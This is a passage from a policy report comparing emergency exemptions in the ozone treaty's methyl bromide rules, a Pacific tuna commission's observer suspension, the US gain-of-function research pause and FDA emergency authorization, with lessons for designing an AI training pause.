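Governments had nominated a total of 15,838 tonnes for 2005 in the first round, and the experts recommended 13,158. The meeting approved one-year exemptions broadly in line with the experts' figures, added a quantity that Spain had requested, and left further requests to the Prague meeting. It postponed an American proposal for multi-year exemptions and required governments that wanted exemptions after 2005 to submit plans for ending their critical uses.

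At a full meeting, other parties can challenge a request before it is granted. In one case, a representative of California's strawberry growers said that the recommended volume was too low and asked for 1,542 tonnes. Jonathan Banks, a co-chair of the expert committee, immediately agreed that the figure should be revisited. The European Community objected that this was unfair to countries that were not in the room to ask for the same, and that the panel should keep to its procedure. Banks then said he had not meant to endorse the number. The meeting sent the request to the committee, which was due to convene two days later, so that the parties could decide in November. Under Decision IX/7, a government with a doubtful claim can use the gas before other parties have a chance to object.

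The meeting also considered changes in circumstances after an approval. A party may ask for reconsideration if, for example, a regulator unexpectedly withdraws the approved alternative or a pest becomes resistant to it. The first possibility was realistic. In the hearing record of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The U.S. Agricultural Sector Relief Act of 2012* (2013), the subcommittee's chairman, Ed Whitfield, complained that American regulators wanted to ban sulfuryl fluoride, to which many farmers had switched. These events look like emergencies, but the request goes to the Meeting of the Parties, which may be most of a year away.

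The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the parties called a second extraordinary meeting for mid-2005 after the Prague meeting failed to complete the exemptions for 2006. Both extraordinary meetings dealt with a backlog of foreseeable requests. That was useful, but the first decision came in March 2004, over four months after the failure of November 2003, which would have been too late for an outbreak in a field.

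### What a fixed quantity protects against

According to the campaign group PAN North America, exemptions for 2005 reached 16,050 tonnes after the later additions, including 9,500 for the United States. Twenty tonnes is about an eighth of one per cent of that total. The parties could accept a government's emergency claim on trust because, even if it had invented an outbreak and nobody had checked, the limit would have kept the damage to the ozone layer very small.

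The limit also makes a violation easier to prove. Customs records can show whether a country imported more than 20 tonnes, while experts can disagree for months about whether an infestation was unforeseeable or whether another treatment would have worked. A government that exceeds the limit has broken the treaty even if its emergency was real.

But a genuine emergency may be too big for the allowance. At the application rates the parties discussed in 2004, 350 to 450 kilograms a hectare, 20 tonnes treats 44 to 57 hectares of soil. That could save a nursery or a large farm. It would do little for a region whose whole tomato crop was at risk, and the country would still have to wait for a meeting.

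The 20-tonne limit works only if applicants cannot claim it repeatedly. A 2015 bill in the US Congress would have let state, local and tribal authorities approve up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide for each "emergency event" at each location. Ten affected farms could have had 200 tonnes between them, subject to a separate national ceiling. The local authority would have had five days to inform the Secretary of Agriculture, who would have had five more to object. The bill would also have replaced the test of market disruption with one of significant economic loss to an owner, grower or buyer. Chemical Facility Security News (2015), a blog on chemical regulation, argued that the bill's definition did not require an emergency, only a finding that no feasible alternative was available. Congress did not act on the bill, and its sponsor introduced a new version in 2017 (Chemical Facility Security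 News, 2017).

The treaty has a milder form of the same problem, because it caps each party's emergency use but not the total. If all 198 parties claimed an emergency in one year, they could consume 3,960 tonnes, about a quarter of the exemptions for 2005. That is unlikely, but if a plant disease spread across a continent, a dozen parties could submit notifications in good faith at once, and neither the Secretariat nor the experts could stop the total from growing before the next meeting.

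Twenty tonnes was also a significant amount for a small country. The meeting that adopted the clause heard about the Czech Republic, whose consumption the treaty had frozen at 10.8 tonnes a year. The country had imported 18.6 tonnes in 1995, and the treaty's compliance committee had looked into the excess. The explanation was innocent, since most of the gas had arrived in December for use the following year. But the committee had still examined a quantity smaller than the 20 tonnes the parties were about to allow any government that gave notice.

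By 2024 the emergency allowance had become large relative to critical uses worldwide. The Ozone Secretariat (2024) put current consumption under critical-use exemptions at less than 40 tonnes, so one emergency could equal half of it or more. The parties approved only 3.857 tonnes for 2024 itself, all for Canadian strawberry plants, so a single emergency notification could release five times the year's approved total. A government that declares an emergency can have seven times the 2.85 tonnes that go to the nursery on Prince Edward Island, without the nomination, expert review and vote that the nursery needs.

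If the limit is meant to contain physical damage, the emergency allowance is still modest. Twenty tonnes does no more harm to the ozone layer now than it did in 1997, whereas a fixed cap on computation for AI training loosens as algorithms improve. The allowance is also small beside the exempt quarantine uses, which have stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year for more than two decades. At the 1997 meeting, an environmental group warned that the exemptions for quarantine, pre-shipment and critical uses would let over half of existing consumption continue indefinitely. The warning proved much more accurate for quarantine, which needs no yearly approval, than for critical uses, which the parties reviewed every year until hardly any were left.

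The 20-tonne limit protects the phase-out less well than it once did. When farmers everywhere used methyl bromide, few would have noticed an extra 20 tonnes. Now that nearly all of them have had to give it up, a doubtful emergency in one country would stand out, and growers elsewhere could reasonably ask why they had paid for alternatives. Developing countries were already making this complaint at the 2004 meeting, about large exemptions for richer competitors.

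Shrinking the allowance in proportion to ordinary use would make it too small for any real emergency. An eighth of one per cent of 3.857 tonnes is about five kilograms, enough for a plot of some 120 square metres. A yearly ceiling on all emergency uses combined would limit the total while keeping the allowance useful to a single farm, though countries might then hurry to claim their share.

Under Decision IX/7, the parties are to consider whether 20 tonnes is appropriate when they review an emergency that has happened. If no government uses the clause, nothing in it requires them to reconsider the figure, which can stay at 20 tonnes while the uses of the chemical disappear. Setting a fixed date for reconsidering the figure would have avoided this.

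## A fisheries commission that suspended its observers between meetings

The ozone treaty's emergency clause lets one government act alone and explain its decision later. A treaty body can also put an urgent question to all its members in writing, as the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020 it suspended its observer requirement, one of its main monitoring rules, eight days after its chair proposed it. The suspension was due to end in less than two months, but it lasted until the end of 2022.

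### Observers on tuna boats

The Commission sets rules for catching tuna and other migratory fish in the western and central Pacific. According to Saving Seafood (2025), it has 26 members and oversees more than half of the world's tuna catch. Purse seiners, which encircle schools of tuna with large nets, must carry an independent observer on every trip in the tropical part of this area.

The observer records what the crew catches and throws back, and completes a checklist on whether the vessel fished in closed waters, misreported its catch, discharged oil or obstructed the observer's work. Scientists use the catch records to assess the tuna stocks. The vessel's flag state investigates alleged obstruction. Most observers are Pacific islanders, while many of the boats belong to distant fleets such as those of Japan, Korea and Taiwan. The observers' position resembles that of the American and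 Chinese inspectors in the MIRI draft, who would have to approve training runs on site.

### The written vote

WCPFC's *Rules of Procedure* (2018) allow members to vote electronically between their yearly sessions. These votes normally cover procedural matters, such as calling a special session, but can also decide urgent questions of substance in exceptional circumstances. The chair can start a vote independently or at the request of a member that has made a proposal, after consulting the vice-chair on whether the matter can wait. If the chair refuses a member's request, the member can ask for a vote on the refusal.

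Members then have 40 days to vote yes, vote no or abstain, and nobody may amend the text during that time. A member that does not reply counts as abstaining. An adopted proposal becomes binding after another 60 days. If members reject a proposal, they cannot hold another written vote on it until after the next session.

The Commission generally decides by consensus, which its rules define as the absence of a formal objection. If it cannot reach consensus, a decision on substance needs three-quarters of the votes cast. It also needs three-quarters of the votes from members of the Pacific Islands Forum Fisheries Agency (FFA), a bloc of 17 governments, and three-quarters of the votes from other members. Because abstentions do not count as votes, a written proposal could pass with the support of a few governments if the others did not reply.

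The two periods add up to 100 days. If the chair had used this procedure for the proposal of 31 March 2020, voting would have closed on 10 May and the decision would have become binding on 9 July, after the suspension's planned end on 31 May.

### Eight days in 2020

Borders were closing, and several observer programmes wanted their observers brought home. The FFA's members had already suspended the observer coverage requirement in their own waters with immediate effect, and in a letter of 27 March the FFA asked the Commission to do the same elsewhere. The Commission's chair, Jung-re Riley Kim, circulated the letter three days later (Kim (2020), in *FFA Decision for the Temporary Suspension of Observer Coverage*).

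Kim sent members a proposal on 31 March and gave them seven days to respond. Nobody objected. The suspension took effect on 8 April, as WCPFC's *Decision Regarding Commission Chair's Proposal in Response to COVID-19* (2020) confirmed.

The seven-day procedure was not in the rules. *Managing the Impact of COVID-19 in Western and Central Pacific Fisheries* (Ridings 2020) defends it as a pragmatic response to an emergency, because the ordinary timetable was too slow, and notes that no member opposed it. Penelope Ridings was the Commission's legal adviser by 2022, so this is a sympathetic account. It also gives the clearest explanation of how the Commission dealt with the 60-day wait, which is that it suspended existing obligations without introducing new ones. By that reasoning, a new restriction would still have had to wait, so members could loosen rules within days but not tighten them. An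 AI pause would need the opposite arrangement, with the longer wait applying to decisions that loosen the rules.

The shortcut also gave members less time to consider a proposal, and missing the deadline now counted as accepting it rather than abstaining. When Kim proposed the first extension in May, the commission received only five replies, although one was on behalf of the whole FFA (WCPFC, 2020). But a single objection could now block a decision that needed only three-quarters of the votes under the written rules.

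Seven days was enough to decide a simple request that nearly everyone supported. Korea's proposal in the same weeks, on transhipment (moving fish from one vessel to another), was harder to decide. Members disagreed about whether other forms of monitoring could replace observers, and the proposal needed revision. On 20 April, the Commission approved one part, which allowed purse seiners to tranship at sea in some waters when ports were closed to them. On 13 May, it approved the other, which removed the need for observers when vessels transhipped on the high seas. A request to train a large AI model would probably be more like Korea's proposal than the first suspension, since members would have to judge a technical file as well as an obvious emergency.

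The improvised procedure became an established one in under four months. By July, Kim (2020) was referring to it as "the expedited Commission decision-making process for COVID-19-related issues".

### Nine extensions

The Commission extended the purse-seine suspension nine times, according to the list in WCPFC's *Commission decisions re:Covid-19*.

| Date of notice | Suspended until | Time added |
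|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2020 (original decision) | 31 May 2020 | 53 days |
| 28 May 2020 | 31 July 2020 | 2 months |
| 23 July 2020 | 31 October 2020 | 3 months |
| 22 October 2020 | 15 February 2021 | 3½ months |
| 15 February 2021 | 15 May 2021 | 3 months |
| 12 May 2021 | 15 August 2021 | 3 months |
| 10 August 2021 | 15 December 2021 | 4 months |
| 10 December 2021 | 15 March 2022 | 3 months |
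| 14 March 2022 | 15 June 2022 | 3 months |
| 13 June 2022 | 31 December 2022 | 6½ months |

The suspension lasted 997 days, almost nineteen times as long as the original 53.

Every notice of extension came within nine days of the deadline, and one came on the day itself. Purse-seine trips had averaged 33 days in 2019, so if members had refused to renew the suspension, many boats would have been at sea without an observer and their owners would have broken the rules through no fault of their own. Each late decision therefore made another extension hard to refuse, whatever the state of the pandemic.

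At their yearly session, held online in December 2021, members extended all three suspensions, although they could have rewritten the terms or set a date for the observers' return. Kim (2021) told them in *Decision on Extension of WCPFC Decisions in the Context of COVID-19* that the only change to the text was the new end date. Members also agreed to study how observers might return in stages.

An end date first took effect in March 2022, when the permission for purse seiners to tranship at sea lapsed. Extending it required consensus, and the FFA's members refused. This was probably the easiest of the three suspensions to end. In the letter that WCPFC (2022) attached to its notice, the FFA pointed out that vessels had seldom used the permission and that most port states still required transhipment in port. The United States supported extending all three suspensions but asked for a fuller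 discussion, outside the expedited process, of how to restore the requirements.

That discussion took place online on 9 June and lasted less than five hours. WCPFC's *Summary Report of the Special Session of the Commission* (2022) records that Japan found it very difficult to accept a specific date for the observers' return. Kim reminded members that if they failed to agree, the full requirements would come back after 15 June with no transition. This probably helped produce a compromise, because the governments that wanted more time would have lost most from a deadlock. Under the decision, the suspension for purse seiners would end on 1 January 2023 unless the pandemic changed and the Commission decided otherwise. It did not, and WCPFC later confirmed that the requirement had returned on that date.

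The longest extension also set the date on which the suspension ended. Vessel owners and observer programmes had more than six months' warning, enough to recruit, train and move people. At the session, New Zealand had argued for a fixed date largely for this reason.

### What went unrecorded

The Pacific Community, a regional scientific organisation that handles the observers' data, estimated the number of purse-seine trips from satellite tracks and compared it with the number of trips known to have carried an observer. *Status of observer data management* (Panizza, Vidal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of trips with a known observer was 47% in 2020, 15% in 2021 and 17% in 2022, then recovered to 68% in 2023 and 74% in 2024. The true shares may be higher, because some programmes do not report every placement and the estimated number of trips may include voyages without any fishing.

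The number of purse-seine trips with observer data fell from 1,770 in 2019, when the rule was in full force, to 610 in 2020 and 105 in 2021, then rose to 123 in 2022, according to WCPFC's *Annual Report on the Regional Observer Programme* (2023). This count is a narrower measure, but there is no equivalent percentage for 2019.

The suspension still allowed vessels to carry observers, and a few fleets continued to do so. According to the Pacific Community's count by fleet, vessels from Papua New Guinea, the Solomon Islands and the Philippines made 307 of the 309 observed trips in 2021. These vessels could often pick up and return observers at the same home port. The fleets of Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States made 728 trips that year, none with a known observer.

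The main substitute was satellite tracking. Purse seiners without observers had to follow the tracking rules that normally apply during seasonal bans on fishing around floating devices that attract tuna. For transhipment, governments had to check logbooks, vessel positions and landing records, and the Commission encouraged electronic monitoring where it was available. Satellite tracking shows where a boat is but not which species are in its net, and the crew writes the logbooks that list the catch. On the 123 observed purse-seine trips of 2022, observers reported 37 cases of inaccurately recorded species and 30 of wrongly recorded discards of target fish.

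Those 123 trips were also a poor sample of the fleet. Observers recorded only three whale sharks on them, compared with 14 on the first 73 trips reported for 2023. The Secretariat thought the low number for 2022 had more to do with where the observed boats fished than with crews avoiding the sharks. Philippine vessels made about a third of the observed net settings, and they mostly fish around anchored devices, where whale sharks are less common. Reported cases of crews obstructing or intimidating observers fell from 34 in 2019 to two in 2021, but with so few observers aboard, the drop is not evidence that crews behaved better.

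The missing data also significantly reduced the precision of estimates of the purse-seine catch of bigeye tuna, Ridings told the June 2022 session. Nobody can say how many fish went unreported in the Pacific in 2021, so the damage from the suspension is unknown. By contrast, if a government uses 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency, other parties know roughly how much gas was involved.

### Whether it lasted too long

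The case for suspending the requirement in April 2020 was strong. Some observers took as long as 15 months to get home, and most Pacific island countries were still free of the virus, so moving people between ports and foreign crews put whole communities at risk. Anyone could confirm that borders had closed, but the closures did not by themselves require fishing without observers, because the Commission could have kept the boats in port. Governments were protecting revenue as well as observers, since island economies depend heavily on tuna. The FFA stressed in its letter the need to minimise disruption to the fishery. RNZ's *Observers' requirement suspended for tuna fishers* (2020) reported that a smaller bloc of island states, the Parties to the Nauru Agreement, had suspended the rule in their waters so that fleets could keep operating.

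Ridings noted in May 2020 that conservation groups were questioning whether other monitoring could replace observers during transhipment. By the special session two years later, several members were impatient for observers to return. Tuvalu said trained observers were leaving for other jobs. The United States and the European Union wanted observers back as soon as feasible, though the United States still had safety concerns. Japan replied that its vessel operators had tried to place observers but had run into visa problems, strict border controls and a lack of flights. Korea said conditions had changed little since March, and China described observers caught in Shanghai's lockdowns.

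These obstacles were real, but the record on transhipment suggests that operators could have overcome more of them. In 2021, observers watched only 12% of transhipments under the Commission's suspension, compared with 94% under the neighbouring commission for the eastern Pacific. Japan explained that operators there ask the secretariat for an observer, and the secretariat sends one if it can find one. The comparison is imperfect because the eastern programme has a different structure and the western one relies almost entirely on observers from Pacific islands.

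The Commission then tried something similar. From 15 June 2022, it required operators of carrier ships, which collect fish at sea, to make their best efforts to find an observer or transfer the fish in port, and it required flag states to report any failure. According to WCPFC's *Updated Information Related to the Resumption of Observer Placements* (2022), coverage rose from 19% in July to 48% in August, 87% in September and 94% in October. Reopened borders explain part of the rise. But some companies had also been asking observer programmes that could not help while other programmes had observers available. Once the Secretariat began matching companies with available observers, some placements that operators had reported as "not feasible" went ahead.

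The general suspension excused every vessel, including those that could have found an observer with more effort. Excusing vessels case by case would have kept operators searching and left a record of which ones had tried and failed to find an observer. But this would have been harder to run for more than 200 purse seiners than for the carriers, which needed about 30 observers.

Under an AI pause, a war or an epidemic could keep inspectors away from data centres, and developers might ask to continue without them. Electricity records could show that a cluster was busy, as satellite tracking shows where a boat is, but they could not show what model it was training. Keeping the tuna fleet in port would have cost island governments money they badly needed, whereas most training runs could wait for an inspector with less harm. A pause agreement could therefore let members postpone inspections by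 a quick written vote, provided that the training runs also waited.

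## The US pause on risky virus research and its urgent exceptions

In October 2014, the US government stopped funding certain experiments on dangerous viruses until it had decided how to oversee them, but it let officials exempt projects that were too urgent to wait. That combination makes it the closest precedent for an emergency exception to an AI pause. The government planned to decide on oversight within a year, but took more than three.

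Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, usually by changing its genes. In the disputed experiments, scientists make a virus more contagious or more harmful in order to learn how it might evolve and to prepare vaccines and drugs. The risk is that the altered virus escapes from the laboratory and starts a pandemic.

### What the pause covered

The dispute began in 2011, when scientists revealed that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts that 39 researchers agreed in January 2012 to suspend such work for 60 days and ended up suspending it for a year. In 2014, federal laboratories reported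 a series of accidents. Staff had shipped live anthrax samples that should have been inactivated, found vials of smallpox virus that should have been destroyed decades earlier, and contaminated a mild strain of flu with H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function work, but they made it harder to argue that laboratories could do such work safely.

On 17 October 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would give no new funding to projects that might be "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. Tests on natural strains could continue unless they were likely to strengthen the virus. In a November FAQ, the U.S. Government (2014) added that the pause did not cover computer modelling or work on isolated genes.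 Officials stopped work under existing contracts but only asked researchers with existing grants to stop. Privately funded laboratories could continue their work.

A footnote to the announcement let the head of a funding agency exempt a project by determining in writing that it was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". Epstein considers the word "urgently" important because it excluded necessary research that could wait for the new oversight rules. The exception was otherwise broad. It did not require an officially declared emergency, limit the number of projects or set an end date for permissions.

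### From program officer to director

The only projects that officials thought the pause might affect belonged to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. A scientist who wanted an exception first contacted the program officer responsible for the grant. Staff considered whether the experiments fell under the pause and, if so, whether they might pass the urgency test. According to NIH's *Minutes, NSABB meeting, November 25, 2014* (2014), the file then went to an internal committee, to the director's office of NIH's infectious-disease institute and finally to the Director of NIH. NIH also consulted its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), and notified the White House.

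The final decision therefore belonged to the head of the agency that had chosen to fund the work. A 2013 HHS rule on H5N1 experiments had placed the review above the funding agency, which Epstein says was partly to reduce conflicts of interest. An AI pause would have the same weakness as the 2014 exception if a government that wanted a model could itself certify that the need was urgent.

The first stop orders were too broad. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher, told a federal advisory board on 22 October that her order covered projects including surveillance of circulating flu viruses (KBIA, 2014). NIH later sent clarifying letters to all the researchers it had originally contacted.

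The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity feared that the pause could halt research critical to public health. On 25 November it voted 20 to 1 for a statement urging the government to clarify the scope of the pause and ensure a fast process for exceptions. The pause had taken effect immediately, but more than five weeks later NIH was still sorting out which experiments it covered. Dennis Dixon, the NIH official who briefed the board, hoped to finish within another month. Researchers with urgent work had to wait while officials settled questions they could have settled before the announcement.

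### The MERS mice

Researchers working on MERS had the clearest case for an exception. The disease had infected hundreds of people in the Middle East and killed many of them, and scientists had no rodent in which to test treatments. Kanta Subbarao, a government biologist, had solved the same problem for SARS by creating a form of the virus that made mice sicker. KPBS (2014) reported that she wanted to do this for MERS and questioned the wisdom of stopping "in the face of an ongoing outbreak". Another MERS researcher, Matthew Frieman, said a dozen more people had fallen ill in the previous several weeks.

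Marc Lipsitch, then an epidemiologist at Harvard, worried that people were overstating the merits of gain-of-function research. When he raised this at the November meeting, the coronavirus researcher Mark Denison answered that such experiments were important for creating animal models and that MERS still lacked one. The two were partly talking about different work. A sick mouse can be used to test a drug, while the ferret experiments offered more general knowledge about how flu might evolve. Lipsitch mainly criticized experiments with viruses that could spread among people. He said in 2017 that these experiments "have done almost nothing to improve our preparedness for pandemic", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

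On 17 December 2014, two months into the pause, NIH began telling researchers that they could resume. It granted exceptions to all five studies that used a mouse model for MERS and to two flu studies that it did not identify, as KRCU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) reported. NIH had not yet refused any request, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014). Researchers with weaker claims may not have applied, so the lack of refusals does not by itself show that the test was lenient. Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory had done some of the controversial bird flu experiments, asked the government for a more precise definition of the experiments of concern, rather than an exception, so that he could continue the rest of his work.

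The public argument for the MERS exceptions was about safety as well as urgency. At a meeting the day before NIH's decision, coronavirus researchers said that their changes would make the virus worse for mice but were unlikely to make it worse for people. This convinced Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments, who thought it reasonable to end the moratorium on coronavirus work altogether. His argument did not depend on there being an outbreak.

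Under the written test, an agency head could have excepted any work that was urgently necessary, however dangerous it was. NIH probably found the MERS decision easier because the work seemed both urgent and fairly safe. Under an AI pause, proposed training would often have only one of these qualities. Training a stronger model to find software flaws might be urgent but dangerous, while a small repair to a faulty model might be safe enough to permit whether or not it was urgent. An exemption clause should therefore require officials to assess urgency and safety separately.

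### A one-year review that took 38 months

NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover and sent letters about them to 14 institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). The Service could not determine with certainty which projects NIH ultimately paused. When the pause ended in December 2017, NIH's director, Francis Collins, told reporters that it had stopped 21 studies in all, 10 of which had later received funding through case-by-case exemptions.

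If NIH counted studies in the same way throughout, it granted seven of the ten exemptions in the first two months and only three in the next three years. Two of the other eleven studies were probably the two frozen proposals that researchers submitted to a new HHS review in 2018. HHS approved both, with changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. Researchers may have redesigned or abandoned the rest. The early exemptions went mostly to a group of similar projects with an obvious public health purpose, and NIH may never have used the national security half of the test. In November 2014, the only examples Dixon knew of were related to public health, such as animal models for MERS and SARS.

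The government had planned to finish in less than a year, with six months for expert advice and three for writing a policy. The advisory board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, after 19 months, and the government took another 19 months to put new rules into effect. The White House published guidance in January 2017, but NIH lifted its pause only when HHS issued its own framework on 19 December, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. By then the pause had lasted 38 months, and Epstein notes that it remained in force for any other department that had not set up its own review.

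The delay also affected which experiments counted as urgent. On the official timetable, an experiment that could wait until October 2015 did not qualify for an exception, but it might have qualified if officials had known that the wait would last until December 2017. The board's chair, Samuel Stanley, speaking for himself, feared that the moratorium had delayed vital research, according to WNYC's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017). Officials applying an AI pause would face the same uncertainty if they had to judge requests against the promised date of a full review. They could reduce the problem by reconsidering earlier refusals whenever that date was postponed.

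### Projects that officials found to be outside the pause

Researchers did not need an exception if officials decided that the pause did not cover their project. This was an easier way to continue, because the work did not have to be urgent and the agency head did not have to sign anything. Program staff considered whether the pause applied before they considered urgency, so they could find that a researcher who requested an exception did not need one.

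Some of these findings corrected obvious mistakes, as with the flu surveillance, but others depended on an agency's judgement of its own work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, told the advisory board that an internal biosecurity board had reviewed its projects on vaccine development and antiviral drug resistance and found that none fell under the pause. The Department of Agriculture reached the same conclusion about its bird flu research because its scientists worked with poultry and did not typically put the viruses into mammals. Lipsitch asked whether the CDC projects fell under the pause or under the separate HHS rule on bird flu, and whether the agency was still doing anything like its reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus. The CDC's representative replied that those experiments had stopped.

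NIH also told applicants, in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), that staff might redirect a proposal to experiments the pause did not cover. This is a good outcome if the new experiment answers the same question at less risk, but it makes the effect of the pause hard to measure, because a redesigned project appears in neither the list of exceptions nor the list of abandoned studies.

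The best-known finding of this kind concerned an NIH grant for research on bat coronaviruses, some of it at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Researchers there combined one bat coronavirus with the spike proteins of others (the parts that attach to a host's cells) and tested the hybrids in mice engineered to carry the human receptor for these proteins. NIH decided that the pause did not apply, but it required the laboratory to stop and report if any hybrid grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original virus.

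Critics later argued that the pause should have covered this work. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment had not made it more transmissible. Epstein thinks NIH was entitled to its decision because the rules left so much to judgement. NIH has said the project's viruses were too genetically different from the virus that causes COVID-19 to have produced it. The origin of that virus remains unsettled.

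The growth condition was a sensible precaution for an uncertain case, but it relied on the laboratory to measure and report its own results. Measurement alone could not have settled the dispute, because the pause depended on what scientists could reasonably anticipate. Some researchers objected to this standard because nobody can know a new virus's properties before making it. Epstein answers that any rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to rely on a prediction about it.

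The HHS framework that ended the pause had a similar problem with scope. HHS reviewed only four proposals under it in seven years. But in a survey Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions conducted research that might create the kind of pathogen the framework covered. This gap may be because several of them worked at the same institution and some misunderstood the definition, or because most of the relevant research never reached the reviewers.

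An AI pause based on a computation limit would depend less on prediction, since inspectors can count the operations in a training run. Officials would still have to decide whether a series of repairs counted as one run or several, and a developer might rather seek a favourable ruling on that question than formally claim an emergency. An agreement that required officials to publish exemptions should require them to publish these rulings too.

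### Faster review in the policy of July 2026

American rules on emergencies changed several times after 2014. The 2017 rules provided no waiver. Epstein did not consider this a serious gap, because an emergency grave enough to justify the research should also persuade senior officials to review that research quickly. A 2024 policy introduced a renewable 180-day waiver for declared emergencies. Epstein would have preferred a single, non-renewable waiver, since 180 days should be enough to complete the review.

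On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, but they took 441. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, allows faster review in an emergency but no exemption from the ban.

| Policy | Emergency provision | Conditions | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
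| 2014 funding pause | Exception from the pause | Urgently necessary for public health or national security | None |
| 2017 rules | None | None | None |
| 2024 policy | Waiver of oversight | Declared emergency; waiver needed for an effective response; benefits exceed risks | 180 days, renewable |
| 2026 policy | Faster review | Response to a declared health or agricultural emergency, or critical to national security; benefits exceed risks | Review within 30 days |

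The new policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". A project meets this definition if it aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or changing which species it infects, and if it could cause "significant negative societal consequences". A second category, potentially dangerous research, covers projects that could have such results. An agency may fund these only after an independent body has reviewed them to ensure that they do not meet the definition of dangerous research.

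The independent body should normally give its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the file. The head of a funding agency can ask for an expedited review after consulting the White House science office and the national security adviser. To qualify, the research must either result directly from a declared public health or agricultural emergency and be necessary for an effective response, or be "critical to national security". The policy does not define that phrase, and outsiders may be unable to check whether research meets it. The body must complete an expedited review within 30 days, or sooner for some national security work.

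An applicant therefore saves about 60 days, but the researcher and a review committee at the research institution must still write a full assessment of risks and benefits and a plan to reduce the risks. The policy sets no deadline for either document. The agency must also conclude that the potential benefits exceed the potential risks before it can request the faster review, which is one of the main questions the reviewers will examine. An agency keen to fund the work has an incentive to reach that conclusion.

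The policy makes no exception for research that meets the definition of dangerous, however urgent it is. It states that such work should not take place "in any circumstance". Only potentially dangerous work can receive expedited review, and it must still meet the same standard. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director described the ban as the first explicit prohibition on this research.

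The definition of dangerous research leaves room for some urgent work despite the ban. The policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products or countermeasures against biological weapons, and according to a footnote, officials should weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm to society. Officials who wanted to fund an urgent vaccine study could therefore argue that, on balance, it was not dangerous research, and fund it without acknowledging an exception to the ban.

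The MERS mouse studies would be a good test of the new policy. Adapting the virus to sicken mice appears to change which species it infects, one of the seven outcomes. If reviewers also concluded that the adapted virus could do serious harm to society, the government could not fund the work even during an outbreak. The researchers would have to persuade reviewers that the virus had become worse only for mice, the argument that convinced Inglesby. In 2014, NIH could agree that the pause covered the work and still permit it. Under the new policy, the urgency of an outbreak could speed up the review and count as a benefit, but it could not make a prohibited project eligible for funding.

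The policy does more than the 2014 pause to check claims that a project is out of scope. Researchers must state in writing whether their work meets either definition, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the negative statements each year. A researcher who finds that a project may have become dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Failure to recognise and report such work can lead to the loss of current funding and a ban of up to five years on new federal money for life sciences. These penalties should discourage self-serving readings of the definitions, though they may also lead cautious scientists to avoid useful work near the boundary.

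Scientists disagree about how strict the policy will be. ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, warned that the policy's broad categories could impede the response to future outbreaks. Lipsitch, who supports tighter controls, said that the ways it could be implemented "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The policy's strictness will depend largely on guidance that agencies were due to issue by mid-November and on the independent body they were due to establish by 18 October.

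A suspension of potentially dangerous research began in 2025 and continues until the guidance and the review system are in place. In September, the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that 40 projects remained suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. Some scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. A promise of review within 30 days does not help these researchers until a body exists to carry it out, so an AI agreement should appoint its emergency reviewers before the pause begins.

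Faster review would also help only some applicants under an AI pause. American reviewers can clear an urgent virus project by finding that it is not dangerous, but a training run that exceeds a fixed computation limit still exceeds it however fast the review is. Under the MIRI draft, expedited review could work for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which already need approval. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, negotiators would have to choose between creating an exemption and keeping the ban even in an emergency.

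## Emergency authorization of medicines

American medicines law has the most detailed model for negotiators who want an emergency exemption. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the HHS agency that approves drugs, vaccines and medical devices for sale. In an emergency, it can let people use an unapproved product, or an approved product for a new purpose. Congress created this power, called emergency use authorization, in 2004. The FDA used it during COVID-19 for products ranging from masks to vaccines, which left a long record of officials judging urgent requests on incomplete evidence.

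### Three decisions in sequence

The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* requires three decisions in sequence. A cabinet member must determine that there is an emergency or a threat of one. The Health Secretary must then declare that the situation justifies emergency authorizations for a type of product, such as tests or drugs. Only then can the FDA authorize a particular product.

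The determination can take four forms. The Homeland Security Secretary can find a heightened risk of attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent, or can identify such an agent as a "material threat". The Defense Secretary can find a heightened risk of attack on American forces. The Health Secretary can find a public health emergency that affects national security or Americans living abroad. A "significant potential" for an emergency is also enough, so a Secretary can make the determination before anyone is ill.

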